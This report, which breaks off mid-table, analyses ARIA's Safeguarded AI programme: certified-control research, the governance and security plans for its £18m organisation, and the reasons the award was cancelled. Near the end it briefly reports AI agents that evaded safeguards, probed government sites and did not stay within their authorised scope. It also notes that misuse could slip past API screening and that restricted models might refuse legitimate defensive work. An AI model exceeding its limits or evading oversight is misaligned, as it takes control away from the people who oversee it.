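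Goodall and Belardinelli obtained probability bounds for grid worlds and other small tasks in which a computer can list every state. Given an exact model of the system's behaviour, their method earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier method with a formal guarantee, on all four tasks used to compare them. One task required 96% safety, and the measured figure was 95.1%, with an error margin of 0.9 percentage points. They also applied the method to the video game Seaquest, using a learned model of the game. It scored higher than the other methods and had few violations, but the guarantee depends on the learned model being accurate, which nobody has proved.

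Larger systems tend to have weaker guarantees. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that learning can produce certificates for systems with many dimensions, but because of approximation errors, these guarantee nothing until someone verifies them. One way to verify them is to test the controller on sampled runs, which gives a statistical guarantee. Another is to calculate every state the system could reach, which is hard mainly because it requires tracking a whole set of states through the neural network.

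### Whether a frontier model could do this instead

In all of these experiments, the researchers trained a new network for each task instead of using a general frontier model as the controller, so the evidence so far is that certified control needs specialised training. This training took little compute. The quadrotor controller was trained in about 13 and a half hours on a single V100, a graphics processor from 2017. An organisation with £18 million would not have needed most of that money to train controllers of this size.

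A frontier model could probably do the engineers' work of writing the simulator, choosing a backup, running the training and revising the design when the verifier rejects it. This is programming and mathematics, at which frontier models have improved quickly. No published result cited here tests whether a model can do the whole job for a new physical system. The hardest step may also be one that more programming skill doesn't solve, such as finding a tight bound for a large random system.

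A frontier language model could also be the ambitious policy itself, even if nobody has verified it, because the safety arguments for the budget and for Mehmood and colleagues' design hold whatever that policy proposes. It would be far too slow for the quadrotor, whose controller takes 0.62 milliseconds per decision, but fast enough for a battery that needs one decision an hour. The engineers would still need a world model, a certified backup and a verifier. They might also lose some performance, as Yun and colleagues did when they added the safety layer only after training. A language model might avoid part of that loss by reading the remaining budget and how much of it each action would use before deciding, which would be inexpensive to test on batteries first.

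## Setting up and choosing an organisation to do the work

In its June 2025 call, ARIA allowed applicants for the £18 million award up to 10 pages to explain how they would carry out the four objectives and up to 40 to explain how they would set up and govern the organisation. It required high standards of governance and security because a working version of the technology could harm other people if the organisation managed or protected it badly.

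### Why the work had to be guarded

The gatekeeper method would work equally well with a harmful specification. Someone who wanted a blackout could replace the battery's 0.1% limit with a requirement that the battery run empty with at least 99.9% probability. The AI system would search for a controller that drains the battery, and the checker would accept a valid certificate for it. Dalrymple expected a successful machine-learning strand to "substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce the risk of accidents.

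He concluded that the organisation must, at least at first, keep its results from spreading irreversibly. Once other people have copied a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), nobody can take them back, and nobody can take back a published algorithm either. If the organisation withholds its results, it can still publish them later.

Dalrymple set these terms only for machine learning. Teams in the tooling strand would work in public by default, with open-source code and open-access papers. They could take out patents only if they pledged not to use them aggressively. Teams in the applications strand could keep their products as ordinary commercial property. He wanted the tools to be open so that developers and governments could one day check each other's certificates. That requires a public modelling language and a public checker, but not access to the AI system that found the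 proofs.

### Who could apply

The organisation had to be a non-profit based in the UK. ARIA excluded for-profit companies and universities as direct hosts, explaining only that it didn't expect them to meet its requirements for governance and security. The likely reasons are that a company's investors would profit from an early release, and that a university would find it hard to keep secrets because it depends on open publication and has many visitors.

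This was stricter than the first thesis, in which Dalrymple would have accepted a unit or subsidiary of an existing organisation. By April 2025, a company or university could take part only by creating an affiliated non-profit. The affiliate could share the parent's name and staff, take its money and sign licensing agreements with it, but needed a separate board and legal structure.

ARIA suggested that a leading AI company could set up the organisation to expand the market for its models into critical infrastructure, or that an infrastructure company could do so to become an early supplier of guaranteed-safe AI. An academic institution could create an affiliate or help to create one, and ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples. A new team could also found an organisation without a parent.

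A separate board gives an organisation less protection from its parent if the parent pays most of its bills and lends it most of its staff. The directors can refuse the parent's requests, but the organisation might have to close if they do.

### Mission, board and legal form

ARIA said it didn't know which governance structure would be most robust, so it asked applicants to propose answers to nine questions.

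They had to choose a legal form that would stop future profits from compromising the mission. ARIA's suggestions included trusts, unincorporated associations, community interest companies and charitable incorporated organisations. An unincorporated association is not a legal person, so the people running it can be personally liable for its contracts. It would be a poor choice for a group renting millions of pounds' worth of computing power. A community interest company can trade fairly freely, but the law restricts how it can distribute its assets. A charity gets better tax treatment but faces tighter limits on its commercial activity.

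ARIA also asked applicants how they would make important features, such as non-profit status, as hard to change as possible. An organisation can keep its charter and still transfer its technology to someone else, so applicants had to explain how they would stop intellectual property from leaving through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence. OpenAI shows why ARIA might have worried about this. It began as a non-profit in 2015 but created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital.

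A sensible applicant would have made its purpose permanent but left its technical plan open to change. An organisation permanently committed to fine-tuning, for example, could not switch if a better method appeared.

The board's sole mission had to be to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity and society. Applicants had to propose the board's powers, a way to choose and replace its members, and incentives for them to do their duty. Dalrymple's first thesis had set a more specific test, which required the expected benefits to substantially exceed the risks. The 2025 wording is easier to satisfy because almost any board could claim that its decisions serve humanity. An applicant could have written the older test into the charter and given the board a veto over releases. Members' terms could have been long enough that nobody could easily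 remove them for using it.

### Deciding what to release

ARIA wanted a robust process for decisions about releasing papers and weights, granting commercial licences and providing API access, which lets outsiders use a model over the internet without receiving a copy. For example, if a grid company in the applications strand asked to use the model that searches for policies, the board could choose among several kinds of release.

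| Release | What it would allow | Whether the organisation could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| One finished controller with its certificate | The company can run its own grid | Hardly, but the controller has few other uses |
| API access | The company can request controllers for specifications it writes | Yes, and staff can refuse a harmful specification |
| A licensed copy of the weights | The company can use any specification without anyone else seeing it | Only on paper, because copies may remain |
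| A paper explaining the full method | Anyone with enough skill and computing power can rebuild the system | No |

The first option is the safest and fits the programme's aim of producing narrow applications from a contained AI system. But the company would have to return whenever its grid changed, and the organisation would have to do work the company could otherwise do itself. API access would be more convenient, but a malicious user could describe a harmful specification as a test or split it into harmless-looking parts.

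Patents are poorly suited to this kind of secrecy because they make inventions public. ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (August 2024) repeated Dalrymple's view that the organisation should protect most patentable inventions as trade secrets. However, a trade secret gives no protection against someone who discovers the same method independently. By 2025 ARIA no longer stated a preference and let applicants propose their own rules, with its standard terms as the default.

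### Security and recruitment

The technical work had to take place in a secure environment, with measures to prevent leaks of model weights and even of concrete ideas for algorithms. Dalrymple had suggested strict confidentiality agreements and rules about devices. ARIA referred applicants to a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, for further measures to secure model weights. Applicants also had to identify which parts of their work needed special protection.

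These measures would have made recruitment harder. Machine-learning researchers often build their careers on publications, and much of this work would have stayed secret. Anyone from abroad also had to be willing to move to the UK. In the first thesis, Dalrymple had called it an open question whether the strand could attract strong enough people to the country.

ARIA wanted applicants to show that they could recruit staff, ideally with letters from people who had agreed to join if the application succeeded. Teams without a full-time chief executive had to explain how they would find one.

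### Computing power and independence

ARIA also asked how applicants would get enough computing power and money without compromising their governance. The plan was to fine-tune copies of a frontier model, but companies own the most capable ones. The organisation could stay independent by using a model with public weights, though that model might be less capable. To use a closed model, it would need the owner's agreement, which could come with conditions.

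An AI company could offer its best model and £6 million of free computing power in return for the first licence to the results. ARIA's ban on for-profit hosts wouldn't prevent this deal, and a small non-profit would find it very hard to refuse. Its board might later hesitate to delay a release if it feared losing the computing power. An exclusive licence would be worse, because the company would control who could use the technology.

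A contract could reduce the problem by fixing the supply of computing power for the full two years and giving the company neither a seat on the board nor exclusive rights. The organisation could also keep a second source. ARIA asked how applicants would work with the AI Research Resource, which provides public computing power to UK researchers. Slower public machines might be worth having if they let the board refuse the company's terms.

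### Ties to the UK and abroad

Applicants had to explain how most of the work and spending would stay in the UK, and how they would work with the country's AI Security Institute. ARIA also wanted them to cooperate with foreign safety institutes, similar non-profits and leading AI companies. It hoped this would make systems compatible and reduce the incentive to race ahead at the expense of safety.

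In its 2024 request, ARIA proposed joint workshops, extended visits and working groups, particularly with countries whose citizens don't need clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which Britain uses to screen foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. ARIA also wanted the organisation to share information important for joint safety, even though much of its research would not be public.

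These aims conflict unless the organisation separates what others need to check a system from what they need to build one. It could, for example, share the format of its certificates or warn others about a flaw in a checker, while keeping the weights of its policy-search model secret. Some cases would be harder. A detailed account of how the model found a gap in a world model would help other engineers close such gaps, but could also help an attacker find them.

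### The competition

In the August 2024 request, ARIA invited responses from individuals who might join a founding team and organisations that might create an affiliate, and offered to introduce them to one another. It planned to open the first funding call later that year. In a later, undated version, *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, ARIA moved the call to 2025 and announced the £18 million grant.

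In this later version, ARIA replaced the original's request for a non-profit with one for a "single organisation", and described oversight as the board's "key" mission instead of its "sole" one. The April 2025 call restored both stricter terms. ARIA may have considered looser rules in between, or may just have chosen its words less carefully.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Request for expressions of interest |
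| 2 April 2025 | Phase 1 call opens |
| 30 April | Phase 1 deadline |
| 30 May | ARIA due to notify Phase 1 applicants |
| 25 June | Phase 2 call opens |
| 17 August | Last day for late, unfunded Phase 1 proposals |
| 1 October | Phase 2 deadline |
| November | Interviews with shortlisted applicants |
| November or December | ARIA due to announce its choice |
| Start of 2026 to end of 2027 | Period of the £18 million award |

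Phase 1 offered £1 million in total for up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months preparing a full proposal. The first application was only four pages long. If ARIA had funded five teams equally, each would have received £200,000, or at least £28,000 a month per person, far more than salaries would normally require. ARIA presumably expected teams to spend much of the money on founding the organisation, since it allowed legal, accountancy and regulatory costs that it usually refuses to cover.

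Dalrymple and Bengio offered each team at least two meetings of about 90 minutes. Teams that missed the April deadline could submit a shorter proposal and, if it was good enough, have the same kind of discussion, but without funding. Phase 2 was open to everyone, including people who had not taken part in Phase 1.

ARIA treated ideas about governance as useful to all the teams. It kept the right to share the general ideas in one team's answers with rival teams, but not anything that gave the team an advantage, such as its recruitment plans.

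A team could sign its contract as late as four weeks after the notification on 30 May, leaving it just over three months before the Phase 2 deadline. In that time, it had to design an organisation, write an application of 30 to 50 pages and obtain promises of at least £3.6 million from funders other than ARIA, though the promises could depend on winning the ARIA grant.

ARIA had made its requirement for outside money much stricter. In August 2024, it had expected only that the organisation would find another funder before the programme ended. Asking for £3.6 million in advance tested whether anyone else believed in the applicant. It also favoured teams with rich backers, which could include AI companies, and this worsened the problem of independence.

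Dalrymple and his colleagues planned to judge Phase 2 applications on technical ability, the quality of the organisation, the team's motivation and fit, and benefit to the UK. Internal and external reviewers would help them. ARIA could also decide that no applicant was good enough.

ARIA's June call says that it had funded "a handful of teams" in Phase 1, and its archived notice about the strand repeats the limit of five. Neither document names the teams. Secondary listings name Conjecture (a London AI company), the Manufacturing Technology Centre (an industrial research organisation in Coventry) and Recursive Safeguarding. If the listings are right, Conjecture would have needed a separate non-profit to receive the larger award. ARIA allowed teams to publish their answers about governance but didn't require it, and the notice includes none of their plans.

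### What £21.6 million could pay for

With the minimum outside funding, the organisation would have had £21.6 million for two years. ARIA left applicants to decide how to divide it, so the following budget is an invented example. The staff figures include salaries, pensions and employment taxes.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 25 people at £180,000 a year each | £9.0m |
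| Computing power | 3 million processor-hours at £2 each | £6.0m |
| Security | Specialist staff, equipment and outside testing | £2.5m |
| Offices, legal advice and travel | £750,000 a year | £1.5m |
| Management and administration | 5 people at £120,000 a year each | £1.2m |
| Reserve | For unexpected costs | £1.4m |
| Total | | £21.6m |

Three million processor-hours is about 170 processors running continuously for two years. This would be plenty for training specialised controllers, since it would be enough to repeat the training run for Yun and colleagues' quadrotor more than 200,000 times.

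The organisation's budget would not have been nearly enough to develop a frontier model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, or about £80 million. That is over three times the organisation's whole budget, and leading developers have spent far more since. The organisation would therefore have had to start from someone else's model, as ARIA intended.

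High salaries could easily exhaust this budget. Frontier companies compete for the same researchers, and if the average cost per researcher doubled to £360,000 a year, 25 researchers would use up the entire £18 million ARIA grant in two years. The organisation could hire 12 or 13 people instead, but it would then have only about three for each objective. It could also look for people who would accept lower pay because they cared about the mission. ARIA's criteria favoured such people anyway, but relying on finding 25 of them would be risky.

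A new organisation would also need time to hire. If the 25 researchers arrived at a steady rate over the first six months, the organisation would save about £1.1 million but lose an eighth of their planned working time. An affiliate could start faster by borrowing staff from its parent, but would give up some independence.

### One guarded organisation or several open groups

If ARIA had divided the same £21.6 million equally among five groups, each would have had £4.3 million, which in proportion would have paid for five researchers and about 34 processors. If each group handled dangerous weights, each would also have needed proper security. At £2.5 million per group, that would have cost £12.5 million, more than half the total. Funding several secured groups would therefore have made little sense at this scale, but funding several open groups might have.

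Open groups would have had a strong advantage in exploring ideas. ARIA said in April 2025 that it didn't know which approaches would work best. It asked applicants to list many research directions and expected them to drop most of these as they learned more. A single organisation can do this, but its managers may be slow to abandon the directions that won them the award. Independent groups can disagree for longer, and each can publish evidence that the others are wrong.

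Secrecy also makes some results harder to trust. If the organisation produces a sound proof, an outsider can verify it with the public checker without knowing how it was found. But Dalrymple also accepted estimates that are correct only in the limit, and these weaker guarantees need more outside scrutiny. To judge one, an outsider would want to test the network on rare cases and examine how the organisation trained it, but secrecy allows very little of this.

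The programme had some plans for outside scrutiny. ARIA funded six teams to do sociotechnical work, which it expected to test the organisation's process for approving releases. Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations led a project on AI-enabled governance for advanced AI research organisations. Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang worked on verifying the safety of AI while preserving privacy. Such work might eventually let an outsider confirm a claim about a secret model without seeing the model.

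The benefit of securing the work depends on whether other people could build something similar. Many of the methods are already public, including neural certificates and shields, so the main thing to protect would have been a frontier model trained to use them well. When ARIA later changed its plans for the applications strand, it wrote that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If an attacker can get a comparable model elsewhere, securing one non-profit's weights prevents much less misuse. It could still be worthwhile if the non-profit's model were much better than the alternatives.

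A mixed arrangement might have worked better than either extreme. Dalrymple wanted the drafting assistants to be only roughly human-level, and a tool that turns data sheets into readable battery models would add little to an attacker's abilities. Open groups could have built these assistants and published test problems for all four objectives. The guarded organisation could have used everything they published and concentrated its security on the model that searches for policies. But the objectives depend on one another, so if that model kept finding policies that exploited gaps in the open groups' world models, the organisation would have to decide each time how much it could safely tell them.

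## Deciding whether the award was still worth making

An organisation that made AI systems better at writing safety proofs would be worth £18 million only if nobody else was about to do the same. To test this, ARIA asked applicants in both of its 2025 calls to forecast how their measure of progress on each objective would change over two years. The forecast had to allow for general improvements in AI, assuming no slowdown.

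Suppose an off-the-shelf model could certify 30% of a set of battery networks at the start of 2026, and an applicant promised to reach 90% by the end of 2027. If the general models of late 2027 would reach 80% anyway, the award would add only 10 percentage points, not 60. ARIA applies the same test to whole programmes. Dalrymple opened the first thesis by saying that an ARIA programme should seek a capability that "is unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention".

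### How ARIA stopped the competition

ARIA had warned applicants in April 2025 that it might fund nobody if no team gave it enough confidence. Shortly before full applications were due at 1 pm on 1 October, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select no one. They were Nora Ammann, then the programme's Technical Specialist, and Ant Rowstron, who had joined in June as ARIA's first Chief Technology Officer.

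In his interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that he could abandon the process so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive, who approved. Dalrymple's account doesn't mention any outside reviewer or Bengio, the Scientific Director.

Neither ARIA's interview nor its archived notice of the cancellation gives a date for the decision. ARIA most likely made it in September 2025. It published the interview on 28 November, 11 days after its planned date for notifying applicants.

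The Phase 1 teams were probably finishing their applications when the decision came. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists two three-month awards under the programme, £99,975 to the Manufacturing Technology Centre on 10 July and £106,750 to Recursive Safeguarding on 18 July. Their size and length suggest they were Phase 1 awards. If so, both contracts ran past the 1 October deadline.

Dalrymple said that the work itself had become much less valuable, which would have counted against even an excellent applicant. He didn't say that the teams were weak, which was the reason ARIA had warned about in April.

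ARIA described the change to Parliament more briefly. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists changes to Safeguarded AI among the agency's responses to "early learnings across programmes". Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, wrote there that Programme Directors need the freedom to stop projects when things don't work out. However, ARIA cancelled this project before it started, because other people's work was going so well.

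### What a head start would have been worth

Dalrymple's argument has three steps:

1. Each of the last four or five frontier models was more capable than he had expected it to be by then, and METR's measurements exceeded expectations in the same way.
2. Many of the capabilities the programme needed would therefore appear soon without the award.
3. A dedicated team would therefore add much less than he had thought when he designed the programme.

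He gave no figures for what he had expected, so nobody else can check how large the surprise was. He may have been surprised repeatedly because AI was improving faster than he had assumed, or because a single jump, such as a new training technique, had put every later model above his forecast without changing the rate of improvement. Only a faster rate would keep shortening the time a specialised team could stay ahead.

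The effect of the rate is easy to calculate. Suppose specialised training lets the team's model handle tasks four times as long as a general model can. General models need two doublings of their time horizon to catch up, so:

lead = log₂(4) × doubling time = 2 × doubling time

The lead is 14 months if horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated in early 2025, and eight months if they double every four.

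If time horizons double faster, general models could also do the work on their own sooner. Suppose the hardest job in the gatekeeper workflow would take a skilled engineer 160 hours, about a working month. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about three and a half hours by METR's later figures. A 160-hour horizon was about five and a half doublings away.

| | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
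|---|---|---|
| General models reach 160 hours | October 2028 | June 2027 |
| A team with a fourfold lead reaches 160 hours | August 2027 | October 2026 |
| Value of the lead | 14 months | 8 months |

The programme ends in December 2027. At the slower rate, the target would have been met during the programme with the award and almost a year late without it. At the faster rate, general models would reach it in time without help.

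The team could not have used all of an eight-month lead either. ARIA's timetable had the full specification of the modelling language due in September 2026, and the software around it due in August or September 2027. A model ready in October 2026 would have had to work with unfinished tools, although early versions of those tools would have been somewhat useful. By the time the software was complete, general models would have caught up.

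This is a good argument for stopping, but it depends on the invented multiple of four. Each further doubling of the team's advantage adds another doubling time to its lead. If general training hardly improves performance on a task, a specialised team might achieve a 64-fold advantage. That is six doublings, which even at the faster rate would give a lead of two years, the whole length of the award. The lead also lasts only if the team can repeat its training on each new frontier model, rather than staying with the one it chose at the start.

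### What METR and Epoch measured

METR, a non-profit, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The time horizon METR usually reports is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. If horizons had doubled every seven months, GPT-5 would have reached only about 100 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, but even a 20% cut would leave GPT-5 at about 170 minutes. The rate of improvement had therefore risen, which supports the first step of Dalrymple's argument, although he couldn't have seen these exact figures before he stopped the competition. METR's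 January figures imply a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, with an 80% success rate.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes values above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks, so these measurements can't show whether horizons kept doubling at the same rate after the spring.

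*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), published in the same month as ARIA's first call, projected that AI agents might manage week-long software tasks by early 2027. If the length of task they can manage doubles every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach a 40-hour week by about August or September, several months ahead of that projection. The paper also warned that trends in short tasks may not predict performance on longer ones. That warning applies to the 160-hour example, which extends the trend to tasks ten times longer than any METR can now measure reliably.

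In the second thesis, Ammann added Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to the evidence. Epoch, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale so that it can compare models that weren't all tested on the same ones. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The earlier rate was therefore about 8 points a year.

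Dalrymple published the first thesis in February 2024, two months before that change. If he had projected the earlier rate from April 2024 to September 2025, he would have expected a gain of about 11 points, but the later rate gave about 21. That gap could be a simple explanation for his repeated surprise. His bet on continued progress also seems to have been right so far. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167, a gain of about 16 points a year.

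However, a point on the index doesn't correspond to any particular task. Nobody can tell from a gain of 17 points whether a model can now certify a grid controller, or whether it will notice that a battery model has no capacity limit.

Ammann's third piece of evidence was MirrorCode, a test in which AI systems rebuild existing software. Adamczewski, Rein and colleagues published its preliminary results for Epoch in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job they estimated would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. Even the lower estimate is impressive, but the two estimates are about three doublings apart, or a year of progress at the faster rate.

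Ammann cited this result to support her claim that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Her example gives no running time for the model and estimates the human work in weeks of engineering, so the claim goes further than the evidence. The result also came at least six months after ARIA had stopped the selection, so it couldn't have informed the decision, though it supports it in hindsight.

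### From software to power grids

The second step of Dalrymple's argument applies evidence about software to world models, probabilities and controllers. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much the type of task can matter. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, but it completed a MirrorCode task estimated at 80 to 680 hours. The figures aren't fully comparable, because METR's is based on a 50% success rate across many tasks and the other on a single success. Still, the kind of work probably explains part of the difference. A model rebuilding an existing program can check its work against the original and correct its mistakes.

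Proof search has the same advantage. A proof checker can test every attempt, and wrong attempts waste only computing time. If a model succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one valid proof. A 50% time horizon is therefore a useful measure for this work. The results on textbook theorems and verified software suggest that general models have gained much of the capability that objective (c) needed.

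Engineers have no original to compare a world model with. If half of an AI system's battery models contain a serious error, five drafts will usually include several bad ones, and the engineers still have to find out which. A longer time horizon may even add to their work, since the AI system will produce larger models for them to review. Dalrymple's conclusion has the least support here, and the evidence he cited doesn't address it.

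For calibrated inference, the answer depends on how engineers use the model. If they have it write a program that trains an inference network, that is ordinary software work, and they can test the network automatically on simulated logs. They could instead ask a chatbot for the probability, but even Potash's best result had an average inconsistency 15 times the battery's whole risk limit. General AI progress can therefore produce a model that writes the program sooner than one whose probability estimates can be trusted.

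Certified control has a checker but may lack a method that scales to many variables. Kong and colleagues managed five variables with a check that goes cell by cell. With ten divisions per variable, each added variable multiplies the number of cells by ten, so making the check 1,000 times faster would only raise the limit to eight. Twenty interacting batteries need at least 20 variables. A frontier model that only writes better code wouldn't solve this, because somebody would have to discover a better kind of certificate.

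The award-holder would have faced that obstacle too. A weakness in general models is a reason to fund a team only if the team could overcome it. With two years and perhaps 25 researchers, the team might have found better certificates for large random systems, but existing results give little reason to expect that. World modelling was probably a better opportunity, because the team could have worked with engineers to collect realistic drafts, record the mistakes and train models to ask better questions.

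ARIA could have tested the second step directly and cheaply by setting a small task for each objective and running every new frontier model on it. If scores on battery networks had risen as quickly as scores on software, the case for stopping would have been much stronger. Dalrymple cited no such results in the interview.

### Whether dangerous AI had become openly available

ARIA gave two further reasons in 2026 for changing the rest of the programme. When it changed the applications strand, it cited the disproved hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. That strand was meant to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service.

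If anyone can already use a dangerous model, offering a safer service alongside it doesn't remove the danger. An attacker would still use the general model even if grid operators chose the certified controller. This makes defending infrastructure more urgent and is a sensible reason to move the applications strand towards cybersecurity, but ARIA did not give it as a reason for stopping the £18 million award.

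OpenAI's later behaviour complicates the claim. On 1 September 2026, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. It limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. So a developer may still hold back its most dangerous capabilities, which is close to what the original hypothesis assumed.

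The restriction may not last. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Meanwhile, other developers publish the weights of capable models. In September 2026, Xiaomi reported that its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability; the best closed model at the time scored 58. These scores suggest that open models aren't far behind, although the index doesn't measure cyber ability in particular. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treated open-weight models as a separate source of uncontrolled harm in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which has a section on stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

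ARIA's hypothesis is therefore only partly false. Developers can keep their strongest cyber models restricted for a while, but probably not long enough to base a whole strategy on secrecy.

The access limits also weaken the argument for cancelling the award, because frontier models can replace a dedicated team only if the programme's engineers are allowed to use them. A model that refuses advanced cyber requests might also refuse legitimate defensive work, such as looking for weaknesses in a grid's control software. In September 2026 OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A well-secured British non-profit might have been well placed to negotiate early access to such models. But ARIA's other teams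 could ask for access too, and doing so would cost much less than £18 million.

### The prospect of international agreement

Ammann gave the other reason in the second thesis, which says that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient.

Agreement had been central to Dalrymple's original strategy, whose illustrative figures put the research time at 13 years even after a successful programme.

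By January 2026 Dalrymple thought much less time might remain. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that he told the *Guardian* it was "not science fiction" to project that, within five years, machines would do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people. If that is right, a method that needs 13 years would arrive eight years too late, however good its first demonstration is. Rivals would have to agree to wait for it, which is much harder to ask of them than adopting something that already works.

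Governments began to talk more about advanced AI during 2026. In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, though it needs the support of both countries. None of this is an agreement on gatekeepers. Setting up a channel for reporting incidents is a far smaller commitment for a government than barring its companies from deploying powerful AI without a mathematical certificate.

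A lower chance of agreement makes the machine-learning strand's planned demonstration less valuable, since a large part of its purpose was to change rivals' expectations. A safer controller would still be just as valuable to a company that wants one. A grid operator, for example, could save money with it even if governments never signed an agreement.

### The case for making the award anyway

The best reason to have made the award is that general AI progress is uneven across kinds of work. AI companies improve what customers pay for and what they can score automatically. Few customers pay for accurate estimates of one-in-a-thousand risks or for certificates about random physical systems. If time horizons on that work doubled only once a year, a fourfold lead would last 24 months, as long as the award itself. METR's figures wouldn't show this slower progress because they cover software tasks.

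Dalrymple replied that ARIA could change what the companies train on. He said they were eager for new and difficult tasks, and that an open-source toolkit with worked examples would let them train models to write code with machine-checked proofs. The toolkit could reach many more users than one guarded organisation and cost ARIA less. But the companies have to choose to use it, and they will probably find proving things about software more attractive than modelling a British battery network. Proofs can also be checked automatically, which gives a reward signal for training, whereas someone has to judge whether a world model is faithful. His plan is therefore most convincing for the capabilities that were already improving fastest.

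In January 2026 Dalrymple himself doubted that the science of making AI systems reliable would arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He thought the next best thing was to control and mitigate the harm. His doubt about timing also applied to funding that science through the award, which would have produced its main results at the end of 2027, and only if a new organisation had hired well and chosen the right methods.

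The organisation would also have done work that new models don't replace. Under ARIA's timetable, it was to approve the software teams' requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of their code in August or September 2027. It would have been the only group responsible for making sure that drafting, inference, verification and control worked together. Without it, ARIA needs someone else to find out, for example, whether the world models are too large for the verifier. But coordination alone wouldn't justify £18 million, because ARIA could pay a small team to do it and let that team use whichever frontier model was best at the time.

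Keeping the award could also have insured the programme against a stall in AI progress. Cancelling it made sense if frontier AI kept improving, as ARIA had told applicants to assume. If progress had stalled in 2026, the programme would have had neither the models it expected nor a specialised team. In September 2026 OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models after its agents had evaded safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. By then, however, general models could already prove most of the textbook results in AutoformBench, so a slowdown that late would have left the programme with much of what it had hoped to gain, at least for proofs.

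ARIA could have put less money at risk by staging the award. A quarter of the money, £4.5 million, would have paid for the first six months, after which ARIA could have compared the team's results with those of the newest general model. But a new organisation would have spent much of those six months hiring. Staff would also have been reluctant to leave secure jobs, or move to the UK, for a post that might last only six months.

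Waiting for the applications would have made the decision much easier. ARIA had asked the teams to measure off-the-shelf tools on all four objectives and to forecast what general AI would achieve without them. Their answers were the most direct evidence anyone was likely to produce on whether the award was worth making. If Dalrymple was more than 50% sure that he would choose nobody, stopping early was considerate to the teams, which still had to finish applications of up to 50 pages and secure £3.6 million in conditional funding. But ARIA could have cancelled the award and still asked the funded teams for those answers.

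## Moving the money and the unfinished tasks

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tooling strand. In its February 2025 funding call, it had already offered £14.2 million for all the strand's software, which comprises the system that stores and checks models and the interfaces people use to work with it. If the whole £18 million had gone to the same work, that budget would have more than doubled, to £32.2 million. Ammann wrote in the second thesis that the money would make the tools more ambitious and speed up their delivery, but she didn't say how it would be divided. By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all of the strand's funding.

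ARIA had originally wanted the tools for controllers of physical systems, but in November 2025 Dalrymple told ARIA that they should also help people verify software and hardware, audit groups of AI agents and work with knowledge that is less formal. He now expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought, and work on software produces results faster than work on a power grid. His first candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Firewalls matter to power grids, water systems and air traffic control because these now use the internet for connections that once ran on dedicated wires.

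By May 2026 Dalrymple had become the programme's Technical Advisor. Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him as Programme Director. ARIA said her appointment did not change the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives. The extra money therefore probably went to new projects, unless ARIA had already amended the contracts. During 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second call for applications in physical systems and redirected that strand towards cybersecurity.

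Ammann's second thesis divides tooling into theory, infrastructure, human-AI interaction and sociotechnical work. None of these parts is responsible for training an AI system.

### Who does the four tasks now

| Original objective | Who does it now | What has no clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| (a) World modelling | General-purpose models, in workspaces that the human-AI interaction teams build | Measuring whether the drafts are faithful |
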